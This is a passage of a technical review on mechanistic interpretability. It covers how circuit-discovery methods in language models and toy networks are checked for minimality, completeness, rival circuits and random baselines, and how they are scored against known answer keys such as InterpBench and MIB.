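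In very small networks, researchers can try every circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, and found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Somewhat larger toy networks had too many circuits to try them all, so the researchers tried only those with few connections.

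Mahdavi and colleagues used full enumeration to check greedy search. They designed seven types of scoring rule for ten components, including rules with pairs of substitutes, pairs needed together, and two separate circuits of equally small size. Ten components have only 1,024 subsets, so they could check every subset to find the smallest passing circuit. They ran three versions of each type and allowed each search up to 200 evaluations. Greedy backward elimination found a circuit of the minimum size in all 21 cases. Their own method, which deletes and swaps groups of components, missed the minimum in 11 cases, although its circuits averaged at most 0.42 components above the minimum for any type.

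This is a good result for greedy search, but the seven types don't include the structures on which it is known to fail, such as pairs of components that cancel each other. Backward elimination also handles pairs that are needed together more easily than forward selection does, because deleting either member from the full network causes a failure.

The ranking of the searches reversed in larger networks with a limited budget. Mahdavi and colleagues hid a three-neuron oscillator in networks of 40 and 60 neurons. Every search kept the oscillator, but they removed different numbers of the other neurons.

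| Neurons | Evaluations allowed | Left by greedy search | Left by group search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| 40 | 480 | 24.0 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 58.0 | 43.3 |
| 60 | 480 | 51.0 | 21.7 |

The greedy search in this comparison was the slower variant of backward elimination, which compares several candidates before each deletion. It ran out of evaluations long before it had removed all the useless neurons. A single pass of backward elimination would have needed only 40 or 60 evaluations, but it wasn't tested, so the table doesn't show that every greedy search does badly on a small budget.

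For the walking model, which has 4,604 neurons, Mahdavi and colleagues tried another way to save evaluations. They kept the stimulated neuron and the 144 motor neurons and tried to delete the rest at once. When a deletion failed, the search split the group into parts and tested each part separately. It could discard a large group of useless neurons with one evaluation, and it split only the groups that contained something necessary.

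This search recovered the published circuit exactly in three of seven runs and found a circuit of the same size in two others, after 66 to 97 evaluations. The earlier group search still had 221 neurons after 400 evaluations. Splitting works well when there are a few necessary neurons among thousands that do nothing. But the earlier group search did better in a simulation of the fly's whole central nervous system, which has 176,422 neurons.

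Mahdavi and colleagues also tested every way of removing one, two or all three interneurons from the published circuit, and all seven reduced circuits failed. The circuit is therefore subset-minimal if the other 145 neurons have to stay. Proving that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the model would require testing every set of at most two of the other 4,459 neurons, or about 9.9 million evaluations.

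## Checking for missing parts and rival circuits

The smallest circuit that passes a faithfulness test can still misdescribe the model. It may leave out backup components that take over when others fail. It may also be one of several circuits that pass, and the test can't show which one the model uses.

### Backups in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues came across backups while checking for missed name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. To their surprise, ablating all three known name movers lowered the model's logit difference by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the ablated model, they found other heads writing the name to the output and added eight of these backups to the circuit. Part of the recovery also came from the two negative name movers, which now reduced the logit difference less, with one of them increasing it.

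Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate for missing parts because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Finding backups requires a different test from the one for faithfulness.

### Two meanings of completeness

Researchers have two ways of testing whether a circuit contains everything the model uses.

The simpler test is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model working. If the behaviour disappears, the remaining components can't produce it alone. Necessity is measured the same way. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this version.

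Wang and colleagues' definition is stricter. It requires the circuit C and the full model M to have similar scores after both lose the same components K, for every set K inside the circuit:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. When K is empty, this tests faithfulness. When K is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with a model with only the circuit ablated, which is essentially the simpler test.

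The sets in between can reveal backups that the simpler test misses. Suppose a network outputs 1 if it has neuron x and at least one of a and b, and 0 otherwise. The circuit of x and a is faithful, and ablating it reduces the model's output to 0, so it passes the simpler test. But if K contains only a, removing K from both makes the circuit output 0, while the model, which still has x and b, outputs 1. The simpler test missed b because removing x breaks the behaviour whether or not there is a backup. This can happen in any circuit with a bottleneck, such as the single attention head in the agreement circuit.

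### Searching for the worst removal

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each of the seven classes of head, and sets from a greedy search:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Pick ten random heads from those still in the circuit.
3. Add to K the one with the largest effect.
4. Repeat, keeping the sets on which the circuit and the model differ most.

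The paper describes step 3 as maximizing the incompleteness score, which is the gap between circuit and model, but its printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. The algorithm uses the gap only to choose among the finished sets.

The random sets and the classes all gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. One of its sets contained two name movers, two heads that help detect the repeated name, and a head that passes information from one token to the next. These gaps showed that the circuit was incomplete, but Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the missing parts because they couldn't say what such mixed sets had in common.

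Tests using random sets and whole classes were enough to show that the simpler 13-head circuit, which has no backups, was incomplete, so those tests could detect at least some missing parts. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

A single large gap proves that a circuit is incomplete. If a search finds none, the strength of the evidence for completeness depends on how thorough the search was. If ten random sets all give small gaps, as many as 26% of all sets could still give large ones, at 95% confidence. A random set also contains about half the circuit's heads, and removing that many may disable both the circuit and the model, which makes the gap small even if the circuit is incomplete. Removing whole classes of heads mainly tests for the kinds of redundancy that researchers already have in mind. Greedy search is a more demanding test, but it can miss heads that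 matter only in combination. One useful check is to delete a known part from the circuit and see whether the search detects that it is missing.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues explain missing parts by how components combine. They built a toy transformer in which two attention heads, a and b, feed one output. Two neurons would behave the same way. Each component contributes 1 when it works (1.5 for b in the ADDER gate) and 0 when ablated.

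| Gate | Formula | Both work | Only a | Only b | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | a + b | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

In a working run, ablating either component alone lowers the AND gate's output from 1 to 0 but leaves the OR gate's output at 1. This test therefore finds both components of the AND gate and neither component of the OR gate.

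Restoring one component of a broken run does the reverse, as in the earlier patching examples. Both tests find every component of an ADDER gate, because each contributes independently.

A greedy search does slightly better because it keeps its earlier changes. On a working OR gate, it ablates a and then keeps b, because ablating both would change the output. ACDC did this in Conmy and colleagues' two-head example. On a broken AND gate, it restores a with no effect, leaves it restored, and then finds that restoring b changes the output, so it again keeps only b. Plain attribution patching finds neither component of a working OR gate because it scores each one while the other is still active.

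The smallest faithful circuit therefore includes every component of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every component of each OR and ADDER gate, but only one from each AND gate. A search that targets only one of these properties can leave out half of a gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues address this by running both tests, ablation and restoration, and combining the effects. Their version of ACDC removes a connection only if the combined effect is below the threshold. They also use the tests to classify connections. Those found only by ablation belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

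This classification doesn't fit greedy search well. In the OR example, ablation keeps b and restoration finds both a and b, so the method would label a as part of an OR gate and b as part of an ADDER gate. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the ablation search keeps many more connections than the restoration search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. The researchers therefore gave both circuits the same number of connections.

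They tested the approach in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a reflexive pronoun task, which involves completing phrases like "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They used ACDC, attribution patching and Edge Pruning to find circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

- **Removing the circuit:** At equal size, ablating a combined circuit damaged the model more than ablating one from an ordinary search. The difference was largest for attribution patching.
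- **Faithfulness:** Combined circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and clearly more faithful for attribution patching. Circuits from restoration alone were the least faithful.
- **Consistency:** Over 30 random seeds on IOI, pairs of ordinary Edge Pruning circuits with 1,000 connections differed in about 90 more connections than pairs of combined circuits did. For ACDC, the figure was about 22.

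In ACDC's IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as heads that signal the repeated name. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the combined circuits is mainly theoretical so far, because they are no more faithful than existing circuits.

### Counting rivals in small networks

A search may miss backup parts, and it may also return only one of several circuits that can each perform the whole task. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their small XOR network. They also counted the ways to interpret each circuit by looking, layer by layer, for logic gates that matched every neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

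They also started from algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement them. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each version, they changed an intermediate step of the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the neurons.

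The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, possibly because the network had less spare capacity.

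They also searched the last few layers of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones, and found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These totals probably overstate the number of real rivals. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 XOR circuits may contain others. But the two algorithms for XOR are real alternatives, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

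### Barely overlapping circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rivals in a language model. They learned masks over GPT-2's connections with a loss that has four parts:

loss = task error + size penalty + completeness penalty + overlap penalty

The completeness penalty favours circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour. The overlap penalty makes the search less likely to reuse connections from an earlier circuit. To test a circuit, the researchers set all other connections to zero and measured how often the model ranked the right name above the wrong one.

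On IOI, two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections were both right 100% of the time. They shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 1.9%. On eight other tests, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11% and had accuracies between 91% and 100%.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these circuits aren't backups, because they are all present and active when the model runs normally. But in their removal test, ablating the first IOI circuit reduces accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though it leaves all but 96 of the second circuit's connections in place. Either the shared connections are very important, or the rest of the network interferes with what is left of the second circuit.

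Another of their experiments suggests that some shared connections are important. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 IOI circuits, which averaged 929 connections each, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. A circuit of only those 11 connections was over 90% accurate.

The researchers then reduced the 11 to a chain of three, which was still right 86.7% of the time. The chain runs from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. This head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally attends to the right name and lowers its logit. In the small circuit, the head receives information about what to copy but not about where to attend, so it probably attends about equally to every earlier token. Since "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, it would lower the logit for "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the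 higher logit. If so, the circuit gets the right answer through a shortcut rather than the head's normal behavior.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the three connections is indispensable. Ablating any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, though ablating any two lowered it to about 31%. When they prohibited all three during the search, they couldn't find a circuit that was over 80% accurate on the whole task. They did find circuits that accurate when they searched separately on prompts that mention the right name first and prompts that mention it second. The three connections therefore look important for a circuit that handles both word orders, but not for one that handles a single order.

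The researchers also prove that rival circuits exist under simplifying assumptions, mainly that each connection adds a fixed amount to the output. Suppose 30 connections each contribute between 0 and 1. They have about a billion subsets, each with a total between 0 and 30, so many subsets must have nearly the same total. If the model scores the right answer far enough above the others, these small differences don't change which answer scores highest.

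Rival circuits overlap more when the test is stricter. When Edge Pruning searched for IOI circuits using only the right and wrong answers, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution. Some rivals therefore exist only because the test leaves out most of what the model predicts.

### Whether rival circuits share a mechanism

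Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing, as the title of Bayat Makou and colleagues' *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. Suppose a mechanism has two steps, with four interchangeable heads for each, and a search keeps one head per step at random. There are 16 possible connections between the steps, so two searches would choose the same one about 6% of the time. An overlap of 4–11% is therefore compatible with a single mechanism.

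Chen, Yang and colleagues found that OR gates usually join heads with the same function, which supports this reply. But Chen, Jin and colleagues found that their IOI circuits differed in how connections were spread across the middle layers. Swapping heads within a layer wouldn't cause that, although substituting a head from another layer could. The reply also doesn't cover the XOR network, where two different algorithms passed the same tests.

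Accuracy and overlap can't show whether two circuits share a mechanism. It could help to take an intermediate signal from one circuit, such as the signal that marks the repeated name, and patch it into the other. If the circuits share a mechanism, changing this signal should have the same effect in both.

Another check uses prompts on which different mechanisms would give different answers. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. A circuit that only counts names should do much worse than the model on the first kind of prompt, because both names appear twice. If two rival circuits give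 different answers on such prompts, they use different mechanisms, and at least one of them doesn't match the model's.

Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control the model. Uniqueness matters more for claims about how the model reaches its answer. For those claims, they suggest requiring researchers to account for the components they leave out as well as the ones they include.

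### A behaviour spread over many heads

Gao and Gao's circuit for learning from examples in the prompt is an extreme case because the behaviour depends on so many heads. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads copy the class of each example sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "readers" attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence. Later heads turn the result into an answer, while the brakes suppress the most recent label.

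To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept its heads and replaced the output of every other head with that head's output on another prompt that used the same two labels. They replaced outputs only at the final position, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

The initial set had 67 heads. Adding 12 that had clear effects when ablated one at a time brought it to 79, and later experiments with meaningful words as labels brought it to 189. The table gives the margin (the right label's log-probability minus the wrong one's), calculated from the reported changes.

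| Heads kept at the final position | Rare-word labels (zorp, quil) | Symbol labels (foo, bar) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 189-head circuit | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| 79-head circuit | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set about the size of the 79 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. Calculated from the table, the shares are 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols. With average activations as replacements, they are 77% and 60%. The averages had to come from prompts with the same labels. When they came from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones.

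The 189-head circuit's margin was more than twice the model's. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, and it is, in the sense that those layers contain no other heads the task needs. But it doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires the circuit to match the model even when K is empty. For rare-word labels, its margin differs from the model's by 1.26, compared with 0.47 for the 79-head circuit. The extra heads improved the circuit's performance on the task but made it match the model less closely, because many of the heads still missing reduce the margin.

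Minimality is also hard to apply here. Ablating any one reader lowers the margin by at most 0.09, while ablating twenty together lowers it by 0.74. Ablating twenty random heads from the same layers makes almost no difference. A pruning rule that allows a loss of 0.1 per step could therefore remove whichever reader is tested first. Gao and Gao found that no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires direct contributions from at least seven heads.

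The readers resemble a very large ADDER gate, in which each input adds part of the output. A circuit that reproduces the whole effect has to include nearly all of them, but many different subsets could reproduce 60% of it. "The smallest circuit" therefore means little unless we state how much of the effect it must reproduce, and a curve of score against size is more informative than a single circuit size.

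The readers aren't interchangeable, though. On prompts with rare-word labels, ablating seventeen of the twenty strongest readers lowered the margin by 0.89. Strengthening the other three fourfold recovered only about half of that loss, and strengthening them eightfold made matters worse. The seventeen must therefore carry information that the three lack.

Gao and Gao describe such groups by what their heads read and write, and compare the effect of ablating a whole group with that of ablating random heads. They found the same main steps in two other models, with different heads in each role. Such a description can be correct even if no exact list of heads is, but it doesn't show that every listed head belongs. Gao and Gao haven't run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which removes other heads first, so some of the 189 heads may be unnecessary even by that looser standard.

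## Comparing a circuit with chance and with known answers

As a control, Gao and Gao ablated twenty random heads from the same layers as their readers. Removing any twenty heads might hurt a model, so the damage from removing the readers is meaningful only if removing random heads does less damage. Faithfulness and sufficiency scores also need this kind of baseline.

### Random circuits of the same size

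The simplest control is to draw many random sets with as many components as the circuit, run the same test on them, and count how often they do as well as the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than a random draw would have a 1 in 101 chance of beating all 100.

*CircuitKIT* reports a z-score instead:

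z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

If the circuit scores 0.80 and the random circuits average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, z is 14. A z-score can mislead when the random scores are very uneven. If 99 random circuits score 0 and one scores 0.9, a circuit that scores 0.80 still gets a z of almost 9, although one of the 100 random circuits did better. Counting how many random circuits the circuit beats avoids this problem.

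Random circuits should match the found circuit's layers and token positions as well as its size. Real circuits tend to be concentrated in certain layers, while a uniform draw is spread over the whole network. Suppose patching eight random neurons in layer 15 moves the score by 2% on average, and patching eight random neurons from anywhere moves it by 0.1%. A search that picked neurons at random from layer 15 would beat the uniform baseline twentyfold without identifying any particular neurons as important. Drawing the baseline's neurons from the same layers as the circuit removes this advantage. Token positions need matching for the same reason. In "The key to the cabinet", a neuron at the first "the" can't carry the subject's number, because the model hasn't reached the subject yet.

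*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares every result with the effect of the same intervention on 12 random neurons that have the same distribution over layers as the neurons being tested. One experiment adds a harder control, neurons that are highly active but have low estimated effects, because changing a very active neuron can disturb a model whatever information the neuron carries. The study also measures numerical noise by repeating some runs with a different batch size. The largest discrepancy was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model, so some small effects could be rounding error.

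When a circuit is made of connections, a random set used for comparison must also contain a route from input to output. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew connections uniformly without requiring such a route, so some of their random sets may have failed only because they were disconnected.

Comparison with random circuits can reveal a bad method as well as a bad circuit. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues tested a method that traces similar vectors through the network without interventions. Its circuits had a CMD of 0.83, which is worse than the 0.74 for random circuits because lower is better.

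### Five hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned comparisons like these into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In each test, the researcher assumes a null hypothesis is true and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely under it. They used a cutoff of 5% for "unlikely".

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What rejection means |
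|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of inputs | Distance of the observed share from 50% | The circuit and the model don't perform equally well |
| Independence | The complement's scores are unrelated to the full model's | HSIC, a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships | The complement still has information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing this connection matters more than removing over 90% of irrelevant ones | Share of irrelevant connections with a smaller effect | The connection is unnecessary |
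| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits it beats | It beats at least 90% of them |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit is worse than removing at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Removing it is worse than removing at least 90% of them |

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests if the data do not reject the null hypothesis, but it passes the sufficiency and partial necessity tests only if they do. A small dataset makes rejection harder, which makes the equivalence and independence tests easier to pass. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these two tests would miss a real difference.

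The independence test pairs the complement's score on each input with the full model's score, then shuffles the pairings many times. If the real pairing shows more dependence than almost all the shuffled ones, the complement still responds to something that affects the model's performance.

Minimality is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which connections are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume it does nothing useful, and measure the effect of removing one of its new connections. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get a reference distribution. They make the cutoff stricter in proportion to the number of connections tested, since otherwise some connections would look unnecessary by chance.

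The sufficiency test compared the circuit with 100 random circuits built from paths from input to output. The circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to reject the null hypothesis.

The three stricter tests were applied to six circuits. Two came from networks built to run a known program, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
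|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings, four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Disputed |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. Its main table marks the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the connections differed significantly from irrelevant ones.

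The equivalence failures are less serious than they look, because the test counts how often a circuit outscores the full model and ignores the size of the difference. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three trained circuits did so on 3–10%. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model would fail the test, while one that is off by 5 in either direction, equally often, would pass.

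Minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues then removed connections, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without changing faithfulness.

All four trained circuits did much better against chance. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a large random circuit is nearly always missing something important. If a task needs 100 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with 90% probability, only about one random circuit in 38,000 includes them all.

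In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits from its complement. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed the test. Strangely, for IOI and Greater-Than, patching the whole model with activations from other prompts did less damage than patching only the circuit. This didn't happen when activations were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

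Bayat Makou and colleagues cite these results as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests. Their own random baselines and those in *CircuitKIT* are based on the same logic as the sufficiency test.

### Building a network around a known circuit

A circuit can score higher than every random set of components and still be wrong. Researchers need a network whose circuit they already know to check whether a search returns the right components.

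One way to get such a network is to write it. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, takes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer components can do, and works out weights that carry it out. Consider the program behind Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x":

1. Tracr reserves separate places in the residual stream for each of the program's variables: the character, its position, whether it is "x", and the final proportion.
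2. It sets the weights of an MLP block so that the block writes 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else.
3. It sets the weights of an attention head so that the head attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones. The head's output is then the average of the ones and zeros.
4. It puts the block before the head, since the head needs the block's output.

For "x a x x", the block writes 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the head's output at the last position is 0.75.

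The resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that every variable has a space of its own. InterpBench therefore trains new transformers to contain a given circuit:

1. Assign each step of a known program to a component of an untrained transformer.
2. Run the transformer on one input, and patch an assigned component with its activation from another input. Make the same substitution in the program, and adjust the weights so that the two outputs match.
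3. Patch a component that has no assigned step, and adjust the weights so that the output stays correct for the original input.
4. Train on ordinary inputs as well, without patching.

Gupta and colleagues added step 3 to an older method. Without this step, components outside the intended circuit affected the output. They used it to train each of their 16 main networks until the network passed both kinds of patching test on every held-out example. Of the 86 networks in the full collection, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit.

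The trained weights had a distribution much closer to that of an ordinary network than the compiled weights did. ACDC's behavior on the InterpBench networks was also closer to its behavior on ordinary networks than its behavior on compiled ones was. But the planted circuits may not contain every component that matters. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of components outside the circuits with averages, there was almost no effect, but replacing some of them with zeros did have an effect. Either zeros are a poor replacement, as many researchers think, or the known answers are slightly wrong.

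Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for their benchmark, MIB. The network has six layers with four heads each and contains a simplified, three-step version of the IOI circuit.

### Precision and recall

When the correct circuit is known, a search can be scored by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the returned components that are in the known circuit, and recall is the share of the known circuit's components that the search returned. If the known circuit has 10 connections and a search returns 20, of which 8 are correct, precision is 8/20, or 40%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. Recall alone is easy to inflate, since returning the entire network gives 100%.

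Both numbers depend on where the search stops. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Conmy and colleagues used for ACDC, does not depend on a stopping point. It equals the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. However, when the circuit is small, a method can have a high AUROC and still have poor precision. If the circuit has 10 connections and 1,000 lie outside it, a search that finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly keeps only 5% of the others returns 59 connections, so its precision is about 15%.

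### How the methods compare

On InterpBench's 16 main networks, ACDC's greedy search separated the right connections from the wrong ones better than learned masks or plain attribution patching did. A randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen result from masks on whole components 74% of the time. Integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. Sixteen networks are too few to establish that the two methods are equally good, though Gupta and colleagues conclude this from the lack of a significant difference.

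Mueller and colleagues scored several methods, though not ACDC, against their known circuit and by faithfulness in GPT-2 small. In this table, a higher AUROC or a lower CMD is better.

| Method | AUROC, known IOI circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Real patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, blending the prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 |
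| Integrated gradients, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching on neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Real patching ranked first in GPT-2 small but last on the known circuit, where it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly there because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone. The leading methods have nearly the same faithfulness scores, so comparing them with the known circuit adds information. However, the known circuit comes from one small network, and the methods might rank differently on another.

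*CircuitKIT* (July 2026) compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, using 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit as the answer key. It checked each method's 15 highest-ranked components against the key. Since both lists have 15 entries, precision and recall are equal.

| Method | Faithfulness, patched | Faithfulness, zeros | Key heads found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
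| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| Integrated gradients, curved path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| Learned masks | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

Fifteen components picked at random would include 1.4 key heads on average, so ACDC barely beat chance. But the comparison put ACDC at a disadvantage, because *CircuitKIT* had to convert ACDC's set of connections into a fixed number of heads and blocks. *CircuitKIT* attributes the poor result to this conversion rather than to the search.

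Bayat Makou and colleagues got the opposite result when ACDC determined the circuit's size. In Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy on the copying task, while integrated gradients circuits with the same number of connections recovered 2–15%. The comparison favoured ACDC because the gradient method took the highest-scoring connections, which may not link to one another.

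No method is best in every case. Greedy search seems strongest when the researcher wants a small set of connections and has enough compute for the runs. Gradient methods need far less compute and do well at ranking whole heads. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in the 2025 competition based on MIB, though the competition scored circuits by faithfulness and not against a known answer.

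### When the answer key is wrong

Contextual decomposition tracks the relevant part of each activation through the network. In *CircuitKIT*'s test, it produced a very faithful circuit, but its top 15 components included none of the attention heads in the hand-built circuit used as the answer key. Twelve of the 15 were MLP blocks, which could not have counted as correct because the hand-built circuit contains only attention heads. The score of zero therefore reflects the answer key as much as the method. The test also checked only the top 15 components, so the full circuit may contain some of the heads in the answer key.

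*S^3martCirc* (2026) still calls the IOI circuit a ground truth and scores methods by the percentage of its nodes they recover. But the circuit is known to be incomplete, and Shi and colleagues could remove a fifth of its connections with little effect. A perfect search would therefore score lower for finding the missing parts and for leaving out the unnecessary ones.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained five-layer transformers on a two-step version of induction and applied backward elimination, a greedy search, to units smaller than attention heads. In one model, the search kept the four units that the standard account of induction predicts, plus three others. Scoring the circuit against the standard account would count those three as mistakes and give a precision of 4/7, or 57%, but removing them cut the circuit's accuracy from 0.92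 to 0.59.

Networks built to contain a known circuit give a reliable answer to check against, but results on them may not carry over to ordinary models. The InterpBench networks are small, and each does only one task, whereas a language model's components serve many, so their circuits should be easier to find. But training them to pass every patching test left them with very small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues think may explain the poor results of plain attribution patching and masks. A method could therefore fail on InterpBench and work well in an ordinary model, which weakens their suggestion that methods that fail on InterpBench will also fail on the largest language models.

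The answer key can also be coarse. In InterpBench's IOI network, it assigns each step to a whole layer, so training doesn't determine which of the layer's heads performs the step. A search that found the one head performing it might therefore score lower for omitting the others.

As a compromise, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in the ordinary way on a task with two rules. With one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and with another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorized pairing. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. The researchers' search then found circuits that differed in structure and function, as it should have. A test like this shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist, but it doesn't supply a full list of correct connections.

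### Several controls on one search: MechRL

Khadka applied several of these checks to MechRL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small network, called a policy, to prune GPT-2 small. The policy starts with the 3,000 connections with the highest integrated-gradient scores. It removes up to 30 connections at a time, or all the connections leaving one component, and gets a reward for shrinking the circuit unless faithfulness falls below a target. After training on variants of IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings, the policy searched for circuits for seven new behaviours without further training.

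Faithfulness here is 1 for a perfect match with the model's output distribution and 0 for a model with every connection cut. The third column shows the faithfulness that remained after Khadka ablated the circuit, so it should be close to 0.

| Behaviour | Connections kept | Faithfulness without the circuit | Known components found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 0.00 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 0.00 | 11 of 12 |
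| Acronyms | 491 | 0.00 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | −0.05 | 9 of 9 |
| Country capitals | 753 | 0.00 | No published circuit |
| Multiple choice | 819 | −0.01 | 3 of 3 |

Random sets of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven behaviours.

Finding 42 of 44 known components is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures only recall, not precision. Each head in GPT-2 small has about 420 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. If a head counts as found when the circuit includes any of its connections, a random set of 480 connections would include a given head 99.8% of the time. The random control is also fairly easy to beat, because Khadka matched the sets only by size and didn't check how much damage ablating several hundred random connections would do.

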